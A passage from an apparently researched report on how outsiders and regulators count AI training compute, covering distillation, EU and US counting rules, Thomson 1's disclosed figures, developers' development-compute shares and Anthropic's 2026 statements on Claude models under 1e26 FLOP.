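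### One student, four totals

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2e26 FLOP, uses 5e24 FLOP to generate training data with it, and trains a student model on that data with 1e25 FLOP. The student's total compute depends on whether it includes generating the data and training the teacher.

| What counts | Calculation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 1e25 | 1.0e25 |
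| Data generation as well | 1e25 + 5e24 | 1.5e25 |
| Data generation and a tenth of the teacher, which has ten students | 1e25 + 5e24 + 2e25 | 3.5e25 |
| Data generation and the whole teacher | 1e25 + 5e24 + 2e26 | 2.15e26 |

The largest total is 21.5 times the smallest, even though the analyst knows all three inputs exactly. That gap is wider than the factor of 10 that Epoch AI allows for a "Likely" estimate.

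The first total is the compute another company would need to train the student if it already had the data. The last is what it would need if it started from nothing, so it better indicates how hard the student's abilities are to reproduce.

Dividing the teacher's compute among its students works best for adding up a developer's compute. If each of the ten students needs its own run and data, the developer uses 3.5e26 FLOP altogether, which is ten times the 3.5e25 assigned to each student. Assigning all of the teacher's compute to every student would give 2.15e27 FLOP, because that compute would be counted ten times.

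But the divided total depends on how many students the teacher has. It would be 1.15e26 with two students and 1.7e25 with a hundred, and it would fall each time the developer trained another student, even though the first student hadn't changed. An outsider rarely knows how many students there are. For most purposes it is clearer to report the student's compute and the teacher's separately.

### What the existing rules count

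The rules that analysts and governments use leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. Epoch AI counts the compute used for pretraining and post-training, but not for other purposes such as generating synthetic data. It says President Biden's 2023 executive order counts compute the same way.

The European Commission goes further in its guidelines for general-purpose models. To decide whether a model passes the threshold for systemic risk, a developer should as a general rule count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But developers can leave out the compute used to train a teacher or a reward model, and the compute for experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something.

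| Type of compute | Epoch AI | 2023 US order | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating non-public synthetic data | No | No | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Training a teacher whose outputs the student learns from | No | No | No |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the developer reuses | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Total in the invented case | 1e25 | 1e25 | 1.5e25 |

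In the invented case, these rules give totals that differ by a factor of only 1.5, while counting all of the teacher's compute would give a total about twenty times larger.

Like Epoch AI, the Commission counts the training compute behind any weights that a developer merges or uses as a starting point. If the developer in the example had built the student by cutting down the teacher's own weights, all of the teacher's 2e26 FLOP would count. Because the student learned from the teacher's outputs instead, none of it counts. One student's official total would be more than ten times the other's, even if the two were equally capable.

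This could matter to a developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites earlier work on how to build a frontier-level model without crossing one, for example by fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model or reusing parts of existing models. The Commission's rule on weights prevents some of these workarounds, but a developer could still use distillation because the Commission exempts teacher models.

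The synthetic-data rule also has a gap. The developer in the example could cut its total from 1.5e25 to 1e25 FLOP by publishing the dataset. The Commission says it excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That is a fair reason when someone else generated the data, but a weaker one when the developer did.

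The Commission's example is about generated samples, so how the rule applies to a teacher's probabilities is unclear. If probabilities count as synthetic data, a student like Maverick could pass 1e25 FLOP when its developer runs a finished teacher over the whole training set. With codistillation, where the teacher and student train together, the same forward passes are part of the teacher's training, and the developer could leave them out of the student's total.

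Some in the industry wanted the Commission to leave synthetic data out of the compute count altogether. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that the compute used to generate data has no direct connection to the data in the final mixture, because developers rarely use a whole generated dataset. Keeping records of this compute is difficult, especially when several models share a dataset. But developers often get good samples by generating many and discarding most of them, so generating the discarded samples did contribute to the model.

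A model's legal status doesn't always depend on its own training compute. The Commission treats later development by the same company, including distillation, as part of the original model's life. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that a smaller version of a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose, however little compute the distillation took. Some of the teacher's legal duties could therefore apply to a distilled model even if the teacher's compute isn't counted toward it. A student with a large pretraining run of its own, such as Maverick, might count as a new model instead.

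### How Thomson 1 applied the European formula

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is a rare public example of a developer applying the Commission's method. Thomson Reuters, an information company, worked with Imperial College London to build Thomson 1 for legal, tax and news work by further training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. In August 2026 the team reported the compute for each stage, using the Commission's hardware formula. The figures for the large version follow.

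| Stage | NVIDIA B200 chips | Assumed utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 85% | 2.5e23 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 64 | 66% | 5.4e21 |
| RL: the model itself | 208, then 224 | 35%, then 56% | 1.8e23 |
| RL: graders | 32 | 35%, then 56% | 2.6e22 |
| Total | | | 4.6e23 |

During RL, the team set aside 32 chips for language models that graded the answers. The Commission exempts the training of reward models but doesn't list running a grader among its exemptions, so including these chips fits its general rule. They account for about 6% of the total, or 10% for the small version of Thomson 1.

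Listing the graders separately lets readers include them or leave them out. An outsider who knew only that the RL stages used 240 and then 256 chips would have thought all of them were training the model, when about one in eight was grading. Chen and colleagues assumed the same utilisation for the graders as for the training chips, which may be too high because generating text usually leaves chips idle while they fetch data from memory.

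The other utilisation figures also look too high. The team measured them on the small model and applied them to the large one. NVIDIA's tuned benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B reached only about 54%, so 85% would be extraordinary for a much smaller team. The team may have measured how much of the time the chips were busy, rather than how much of their peak arithmetic they achieved. The Commission's phrase, "average percentage of GPU utilisation", could mean either. At a uniform 30% utilisation, which Chen and colleagues call conservative, the total falls to 2.1e23 FLOP. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, but the choice of utilisation figure alone changes the result by a factor of more than two. Chen and colleagues mention counting operations as a cross-check but give no result from it.

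The largest omission is Qwen's own training. Prignano and colleagues assume that Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on 36 trillion tokens, the number it reported for Qwen3, though they note that it may have used more. On that assumption, pretraining with 17 billion active parameters took about 3.7e24 FLOP, eight times as much as everything Thomson Reuters added. Since Thomson 1 started from those weights, its cumulative total under the Commission's rule would be about 4.1e24 FLOP.

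Chen and colleagues conclude that Thomson 1 is well below the systemic-risk threshold of 1e25 FLOP. They are probably right, because Alibaba would have had to use more than 90 trillion tokens for the total to exceed the threshold, but the margin is much smaller than their figure suggests.

The smaller figure, 4.6e23 FLOP, is the right one for deciding whether a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* explains that the company does so only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Thomson Reuters used about an eighth of the estimate for Qwen, or less if utilisation was lower. The larger figure, 4.1e24 FLOP, can still be correct for a different legal question about the same model.

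The breakdown also has no entry for synthetic data, although the team rephrased its training text, presumably with a language model. If the rephrased text isn't public, the Commission's rule would include the compute used to produce it. Chen and colleagues say they avoided large-scale distillation, so there is no teacher model's compute to add.

### Learning from a competitor's model

The teacher can also belong to another company. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on data from better-funded rivals' models as one of the main ways a developer with little compute can keep up. The practice is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

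On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

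Even a model's developer may not know its total training compute if the model learned from a rival's closed model. Suppose a company trains on 1 trillion tokens that it collected from such a teacher. Generating them took 2e23 FLOP if the teacher has 100 billion active parameters and 2e24 if it has 1 trillion. The Commission's rule includes this compute if the data isn't public, but the company would have to guess the teacher's size from its price and speed, just as outsiders do.

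Distillation between companies also affects comparisons between countries. Chinese models appear to use less training compute than American ones, and none of the rules above would count an American teacher's training compute toward a Chinese student's total. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Compute totals can't settle that disagreement, because a low total could mean either that a developer trained efficiently or that it relied on someone else's model.

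## How much of a developer's compute goes into runs outsiders never see?

Unreleased teacher models like Behemoth are only part of the work that outsiders never see. Before a final training run, a developer trains many small models to test ideas about architecture, data and training methods, then larger ones to check that the ideas still work at scale. Some runs fail because of bugs or unstable training, and others produce models that the developer decides not to release. Developers also use compute to generate and filter synthetic data. Development compute includes all of this and the final training runs, but not the compute used to serve customers.

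The best evidence on how developers divide this compute comes from three companies. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on development compute in 2024. In March 2026, Denain and Wu extended the analysis to two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
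| Development compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Source for total spending | Press reports of investor documents | Stock-exchange prospectus | Stock-exchange prospectus |

### How reliable are the three figures?

OpenAI's total comes from The Information and The New York Times, which reported on documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. They put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion. But OpenAI had amortised the research figure over "multiple years", so it charged only part of the cost to 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. A three-year schedule would raise total development spending to $6 billion and lower the final runs' share to 8%.

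The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI thinks the totals are roughly right, partly because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and reportedly spent much more than it earned.

Most of the final-run spending went to one model, GPT-4.5. Multiplying the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for its chips, days and rental price gives about $390 million, or roughly four fifths of the cost of all the final runs. If the errors in the three ranges are independent, the 80% interval for GPT-4.5's cost is about $200 million to $750 million, or 4% to 15% of OpenAI's development spending. The 9.6% figure is therefore much less precise than it looks.

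MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending because they were preparing to list on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange, which both did in January 2026. Their totals are more reliable than OpenAI's, though Z.ai's covers only computing services it bought from other companies. Z.ai also owned some hardware, so its true total was probably higher, and the share that went to final runs was probably lower.

A company pays for a model's training months before the model's release, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, for example, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. One quarter is a rough average, and some models will have taken longer to release.

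The prospectuses don't give the cost of each final run, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They started with compute estimates, mostly from Epoch AI's database, used the hardware formula in reverse to get chip-hours, and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.

Because they knew neither the utilisation nor the price, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. In each draw, they used the same price and utilisation for all the models, reasoning that both depend mostly on market conditions and the period. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low errors would have partly cancelled, and the final range would have looked too narrow.

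MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02. MiniMax hasn't disclosed enough to estimate that model's compute well, so Denain and Wu's cost estimate of $18 million has a wide 90% interval, from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%). The 12.2% is somewhat too low, because total spending still includes research on Hailuo. If the other models took 12.2%, the range for Hailuo 02 would put MiniMax's overall share between 16% and 48%.

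An interval of the same relative width around Z.ai's 12.3% would run from about 6% to 24%. So final runs very probably took less than half of development spending at all three companies, but the differences between the companies may not be real.

Outsiders can't reliably use a developer's distance behind the frontier to guess what share of its compute goes into final runs. A company that is behind can learn from rivals which ideas work, skip many experiments, and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's when Hailuo is excluded.

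### Why a tenth of the money isn't a tenth of the FLOP

The percentages are shares of spending, and developers get more arithmetic for their money in some kinds of work than in others. Chips used for research often sit idle between experiments or while researchers debug failed jobs, whereas engineers try hard to keep every chip busy during a final pretraining run.

Suppose final runs take 10% of chip-hours at 35% utilisation, and other development work takes 90% at 15%. The final runs then perform about 21% of the FLOP, about twice their share of the spending. If the other work ran at 10% utilisation, the final runs would perform 28% of the FLOP.

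Heavy use of RL could reverse this. If a final run consisted mostly of RL and achieved 5% utilisation, while the other work still achieved 15%, the final run's tenth of the chip-hours would produce less than 4% of the total FLOP. Experiments can involve RL too, so the effect is hard to predict. Even if an outsider knows that final runs take 10% of a developer's compute spending, assuming they also take 10% of its total FLOP could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

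### Why a chip count gives a ceiling and not an estimate

A developer's whole fleet of chips is easier to estimate than any single run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). The estimate starts from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and uses NVIDIA's sales to work out which chips that power was probably running. A second calculation, based on reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million. The close agreement is reassuring because power and spending are different kinds of evidence, although both calculations need assumptions about the chips.

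These numbers give a rough total for OpenAI's compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's chip fleet began the year at about 384,000 H100-equivalents. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that many chips could perform about 1e28 FLOP in a year.

If this total is exactly right but a single run might have used anywhere from 2% to 25% of it, the run could have used between 2e26 and 2.5e27 FLOP, a 12.5-fold range. Adding back the uncertainty about the fleet, treated as an independent error, widens the range only to about 13-fold. Better satellite images or power figures would therefore hardly improve the estimate for the run.

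A single training run could realistically take 2% or 25% of a developer's compute for the year. If the fleet stays the same size, a three-month run takes 25% when it uses every chip and 2% when it uses 8% of them. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, including $1.8 billion for serving customers, and GPT-4.5's final run accounted for roughly 6% of the total. GPT-4o would have accounted for only about half a percent, assuming the middle of Epoch AI's compute range, 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

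GPT-6 Astra also seems to belong near the low end. Epoch AI counts one NVIDIA GB200 Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s. If Astra's chips were of that type, 100,000 of them would have been about 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A 90-day run on them would have used less than 4% of that fleet's yearly capacity, and a smaller share as the fleet grew during 2026.

A count of the whole fleet does set an upper limit, because a run can't use more chips than the developer has. By the calculation above, no OpenAI run in 2025 could have used much more than 1e28 FLOP, or 2e28 in an 8-bit format. The real limit was lower, since OpenAI also had to serve customers and run experiments, and some chips are always idle because they are spares, out of service or newly installed. The upper limit could rule out a rumoured 1e29 run, but it doesn't show whether a particular model took 3e26 or 1e27. To estimate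 that, outsiders need evidence linking the run to specific chips and dates, as they had for GPT-4.5.

Estimating a company's training compute from the chips it owns can also be misleading. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI built and had used itself. Counting those chips towards xAI's training would attribute them to the wrong company. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show its users.

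Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30%. Adding the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data work, partly because it isn't clear how many of the chips sold were running. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million would have been operating if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

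An estimate of a single run's compute is even less certain when it starts from the world total. If OpenAI's share of world compute could be anywhere from 10% to 15%, and the run's share of OpenAI's compute anywhere from 2% to 25%, the highest estimate for the run is about 19 times the lowest.

The share of development compute going to final runs may also have changed since 2024. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI assistance gives a developer a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. If AI lets researchers write and test ideas faster, the extra ideas are of little use without more chips to run the tests. This argument comes from a simple economic model, not from measurements of how any developer divides its compute. If it is right, final runs could take a smaller share of development compute even as they get larger.

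### One base model, many releases

Even a developer with complete records could find it hard to say how much compute a model's "training run" used, because companies now often build many releases on one pretrained base model. They can repeat the post-training with better data or more RL, or continue the pretraining on more text.

GPT-4o, for example, is the presumed base for some of OpenAI's reasoning models and was the starting point for several other products, including an image generator, a search tool and a version that can operate a computer. Epoch AI assumed that each of these updates used between 1% and 100% of the compute that went into GPT-4o itself. The low end represents a light round of fine-tuning.

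When a model builds on an earlier one, its training has no clear starting point. One could count from the first day of the base model's pretraining, perhaps more than a year earlier, or only from the previous release. The table shows how much the answers can differ for an invented family of models, each built on the one before.

| Release | New training | New compute (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) |
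|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pretraining and post-training | 5e25 | 5e25 |
| B | More post-training | 5e24 | 5.5e25 |
| C | Continued pretraining | 2e25 | 7.5e25 |
| D | A long RL phase | 1.5e25 | 9e25 |

Release D took either 1.5e25 or 9e25 FLOP, depending on where the count begins. The larger number is better for studying how capability depends on compute, because D's abilities come from all four stages. To estimate how much compute the developer used on D after finishing C, the smaller number is better.

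Adding up cumulative totals leads to double counting. The last column of the table sums to 2.7e26 FLOP, but the developer used only 9e25, a third as much. The sum counts A's training four times, B's three times and C's twice. Epoch AI's database records cumulative totals, so adding up its entries to estimate a company's compute would cause the same error. Denain and Wu avoided it by counting a shared base only once.

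They also left out models that companies sold directly to customers without a public release. They judged that this made little difference, since the companies had probably either released their largest models or built the private ones from the same base models with a little extra training. That is plausible but hard to check from outside.

Outsiders often don't know which release built on which. If the developer in the example had trained D from A instead of C, D's cumulative total would be 6.5e25 FLOP, not 9e25. A model's name doesn't help much, because a company can give a new version number to a lightly updated model or to one with an entirely new base.

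The starting point also matters legally, because California's threshold of 1e26 operations includes later training. One more update of slightly over 1e25 FLOP would take release D past the threshold, although no single stage had used more than half of it.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, and gave some of the company's own figures. Anthropic reasoned that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

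From July 13 to July 20, 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Among research and development done by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they exclude work that improved both safety and capabilities, as well as compute for classifiers that screen for unsafe use. It also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so a low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a low share of effort.

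The safety figures don't help much with estimating a model's training compute. The 94% of compute that didn't go to safety could have been one large training run, thousands of small experiments or any mixture of the two. A single week is also too short to show a typical split, because a final run might use much of the fleet in July and be over by September. Even if the percentage for final runs were known, converting it to FLOP would require the total compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes audited compute reports, but these would only partly solve the problem because their main research category combines experiments with training runs.

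Anthropic's accounts provide a firmer total, at least in dollars. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, ahead of a planned stock-market listing. It reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The expense was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In all of 2023, it was $433 million.

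At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, $10 billion buys about 6e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a ceiling on research and training compute, since the spending presumably also covers serving Claude to customers. Epoch AI says research and training took most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, though the split may have changed as revenue grew.

If development took half of the third-quarter total, and final runs took between 9.6% of that half (OpenAI's share) and 22.6% (MiniMax's), the final runs would have cost between about $480 million and $1.1 billion. That money could have paid for one very large run or several smaller ones.

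A run's share of spending also depends on when it took place. Anthropic spent more than twice as much in the third quarter as in an average quarter of the first half. An outsider who assigned a $500 million run to the wrong period would misjudge its share of quarterly spending by a factor of about two.

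## How do outside estimates compare with what developers later disclosed?

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company needs to train its Claude models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this gave up some competitive advantage but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

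A limit of 1e26 FLOP is low for a company of Anthropic's size. It is about 2.6 times the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a training run at that limit would cost about $160 million, less than 2% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An outsider estimating from Anthropic's spending could easily have guessed a much larger run.

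### Which models, and which compute?

"Most" refers to the number of models, and Anthropic's models range from the small Haiku to the large Fable and Mythos. If a company released a dozen models in a year, such a statement would be true as long as seven small and medium ones were under 1e26 FLOP, however much compute the five largest used. McCandlish's remark about the frontier narrows the possibilities somewhat, since at least some of the models under the limit were among the best available when they came out.

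The forum user backslashN soon overstated the claim, summarising it as being about Anthropic's frontier models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed compute estimates on the same forum, replied that it covered most of the Claude models released that year, so Mythos and Fable could have used more than 1e26 FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov thought the models below that figure probably included Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

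The total apparently includes reinforcement learning (RL); according to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed this in a follow-up post. This makes the limit more informative, because a limit on pretraining alone would have allowed a model to use another 1e26 FLOP for RL.

It is less clear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission generally includes and Epoch AI doesn't. A model slightly under 1e26 FLOP by Epoch AI's count could therefore be over it by the Commission's. Neither counts the compute used to train a teacher model. Nesov suggested that Opus 4.8 might come from continued pretraining combined with distillation from Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8 could be below 1e26 FLOP even though its teacher was well above it.

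The total also depends on where the count starts, because OpenAI and Anthropic may keep pretraining existing models between releases. Nesov takes their published loss figures as a sign that they do. McCandlish probably meant cumulative totals, since he was discussing legal thresholds and California's law includes later training.

### Could a developer stay at the frontier below 1e26 FLOP?

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models from 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His article was a same-day response to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that each laboratory adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

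Kaplan used the figure to argue that the size of a training run has become a poor measure of what a model can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news outlet, sets out the reasoning. Algorithms have improved so quickly that they now account for most of the growth in capability, and AI is making research more productive, which could speed up algorithmic progress further. A developer might therefore be able to stay at the frontier without slowing its internal research or ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in a single run. In that case, a cap on run size would do little to slow that developer.

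Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a 1e26 FLOP training run next year could match a 3e26 FLOP run today. But training compute for the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year. A rival with equally good algorithms and four times the compute would still move ahead.

To keep up with that rival at a fixed 1e26 FLOP, a developer would need its algorithms to improve about twelvefold a year while the rival's improved threefold. They would have to be 4 times as efficient as the rival's after one year and 16 times after two. That could happen if AI greatly speeds up research at one company and its methods don't leak. The developer would need a smaller lead if rivals stopped scaling up, or if larger runs brought them little benefit.

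Nesov's reply contains a more modest version of the same idea. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match an earlier frontier model, but keeping up with the current frontier takes more. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3e26 FLOP, and methods that became available later in 2026 made compute three times as effective. A developer could then match Fable 5.0 with 1e26 FLOP, but would need more to match the newer Fable 5.2.

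Kaplan also thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. A developer could move more work into experiments and data generation and keep its final runs small. This makes Kaplan's forecast more plausible, but it also means that a run of 1e26 FLOP could depend on a great deal of compute outside the run. (RL is on Kaplan's list although McCandlish's total includes it, so the list doesn't show what Anthropic leaves out of a model's total.)

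The forum discussion was mostly about what the figure meant for international agreements. backslashN called it bad news for proposals that rely on monitoring compute. One of these, Plan A, would have made advances in algorithms public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. 2001zhaozhao concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that a pause on AI development could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute a model needs before dangerous capabilities appear.

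A run of 1e26 FLOP would still take about 37,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 35% utilisation, which would be hard to hide. Over a full year, the same run would need about 9,000 chips, and a run of 3e25 FLOP would need fewer than 3,000. The concern is therefore strongest for the models that McCandlish described as using considerably less than the limit.

### Nesov's estimate for Claude Opus

Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 series with about 3e26 FLOP. In this estimate, Anthropic used the equivalent of 50,000 H100s and an 8-bit number format. The model had 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens for each of them. The short formula then gives:

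6 × 650e9 × (120 × 650e9) ≈ 3.0e26 FLOP

The hardware formula gives almost the same answer if the run lasted 90 days at 40% utilisation:

50,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.979e15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1e26 FLOP

Their agreement doesn't support the assumed compute, because Nesov derived the model's size from that compute by assuming the model was the best size for it.

If the Opus 4 models are among those under 1e26 FLOP, the estimate was at least three times too high. Nesov considered what would have to change if the true figure were about a quarter of the original estimate.

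The number format accounts for half of the reduction. Nesov had assumed 8-bit training partly because NVIDIA designed its newer Rubin chips to run 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, compared with twice as fast on older chips. This suggested that the industry was moving toward 8-bit training. But if Anthropic trained in 16-bit, each H100 performed only half as many operations as Nesov had assumed. Nesov also halved the number of chips to 25,000, which brings the total to about 7.7e25 FLOP.

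A smaller run also implies a smaller model. At the same number of tokens per parameter, a quarter of the compute means half the parameters, or 325 billion. Nesov had checked the original estimate against Anthropic's prices and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to serve the model. A model half the size should cost about half as much to serve, so at the same prices the margin would be too high.

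With lower utilisation, the smaller model could cost as much to serve as the larger one in the original estimate. That estimate assumed that the chips serving Opus achieved 60% to 70% of their peak arithmetic or memory speed. If they achieved only about 30%, each token would take twice as much chip time for a model of a given size, which would offset the savings from the smaller model.

Nesov's revised guess avoids such a large cut in any one assumption. It puts serving utilisation at about 40% and halves the training data to 60 tokens per active parameter. A model with less data per parameter can be larger for the same compute, so the new size is 450 billion active parameters:

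6 × 450e9 × (60 × 450e9) ≈ 7.3e25 FLOP

The table compares these sets of assumptions. The last column shows active parameters divided by utilisation, scaled so that the original estimate is 1. This ratio is roughly proportional to the chip time needed to process an input token. Memory limits make output tokens harder to compare, so the column is only a guide.

| Assumptions | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Pretraining compute | Serving utilisation | Relative serving cost |
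|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 650 billion | 3.0e26 | 60% | 1.00 |
| A quarter of the compute, same data ratio | 120 | 325 billion | 7.6e25 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Revised | 60 | 450 billion | 7.3e25 | 40% | 1.04 |

All three rows fit the same prices, although their pretraining compute differs by up to a factor of 4. If Anthropic's statement covers these models, it is evidence against the first row. It doesn't distinguish between the other two, which need almost the same compute but describe quite different models.

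An estimator can't reliably infer the ratio of training tokens to active parameters from other developers' models either. For three mixture-of-experts models, the next table shows how far off an estimator would be if they knew the exact number of active parameters but had to assume 120 or 60 training tokens per active parameter. The figures for Behemoth and Qwen3.5 themselves assume training sets of 30 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, respectively.

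| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Estimate assuming 120 | Estimate assuming 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth | about 104 | 1.2 times too high | 1.7 times too low |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 3.3 times too low | 6.7 times too low |
| Qwen3.5-397B | about 2,100 | 18 times too low | 35 times too low |

Behemoth is the best comparison for a large Claude model, because Meta also meant it to be the biggest in its family. Its ratio is closer to Nesov's original assumption than to the revised one. That is slight evidence that Opus is smaller and was trained on more data per parameter, but one model that Meta abandoned is not a reliable guide to Anthropic's choices.

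Even the revised figure of 7.3e25 FLOP could be too high, because it covers only the initial pretraining, while Anthropic's limit also includes RL. It leaves at most 2.7e25 FLOP for RL and any continued pretraining. If Anthropic used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, pretraining took less than 5e25 FLOP, and the original guess was more than six times too high.

Nesov also lowered an estimate for a future Claude model. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next frontier model, according to 机器之心. Nesov had expected a leading 2027 model to take 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic and now expects the delayed model to take about 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit, the same fourfold cut. The evidence for this cut is weaker, because a statement about most of the 2026 models may not hold for the largest of them, and the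 delayed model will probably be larger still.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic had corrected an outsider in a similar way in early 2025. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, published an article on new models and later added a note that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on March 2. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

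The correction implies that Mollick's article had put the model at about 1e26 FLOP. The cost suggests that this was 3 to 8 times too high if the model was trained in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 to 4 times too high if it was trained in 8-bit. These ranges assume $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, at which $20 million to $50 million buys about 1.2e25 to 3.1e25 FLOP in 16-bit. The remark about cost is therefore more useful than the remark about FLOP, which doesn't show how far below 1e26 the model was.

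Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from Anthropic's own comments about the cost, so its apparent accuracy beside these figures doesn't make it a successful prediction. Testing outside estimates would require one that someone made before seeing the disclosure.

Anyone who took the promise of much bigger models to mean training runs well above 1e26 FLOP would have overestimated most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The promise and the 2026 statement can both still be true, because a model trained with 9e25 FLOP would have used about three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the largest of the 2026 models may have passed 1e26.

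### The estimates beside the disclosures

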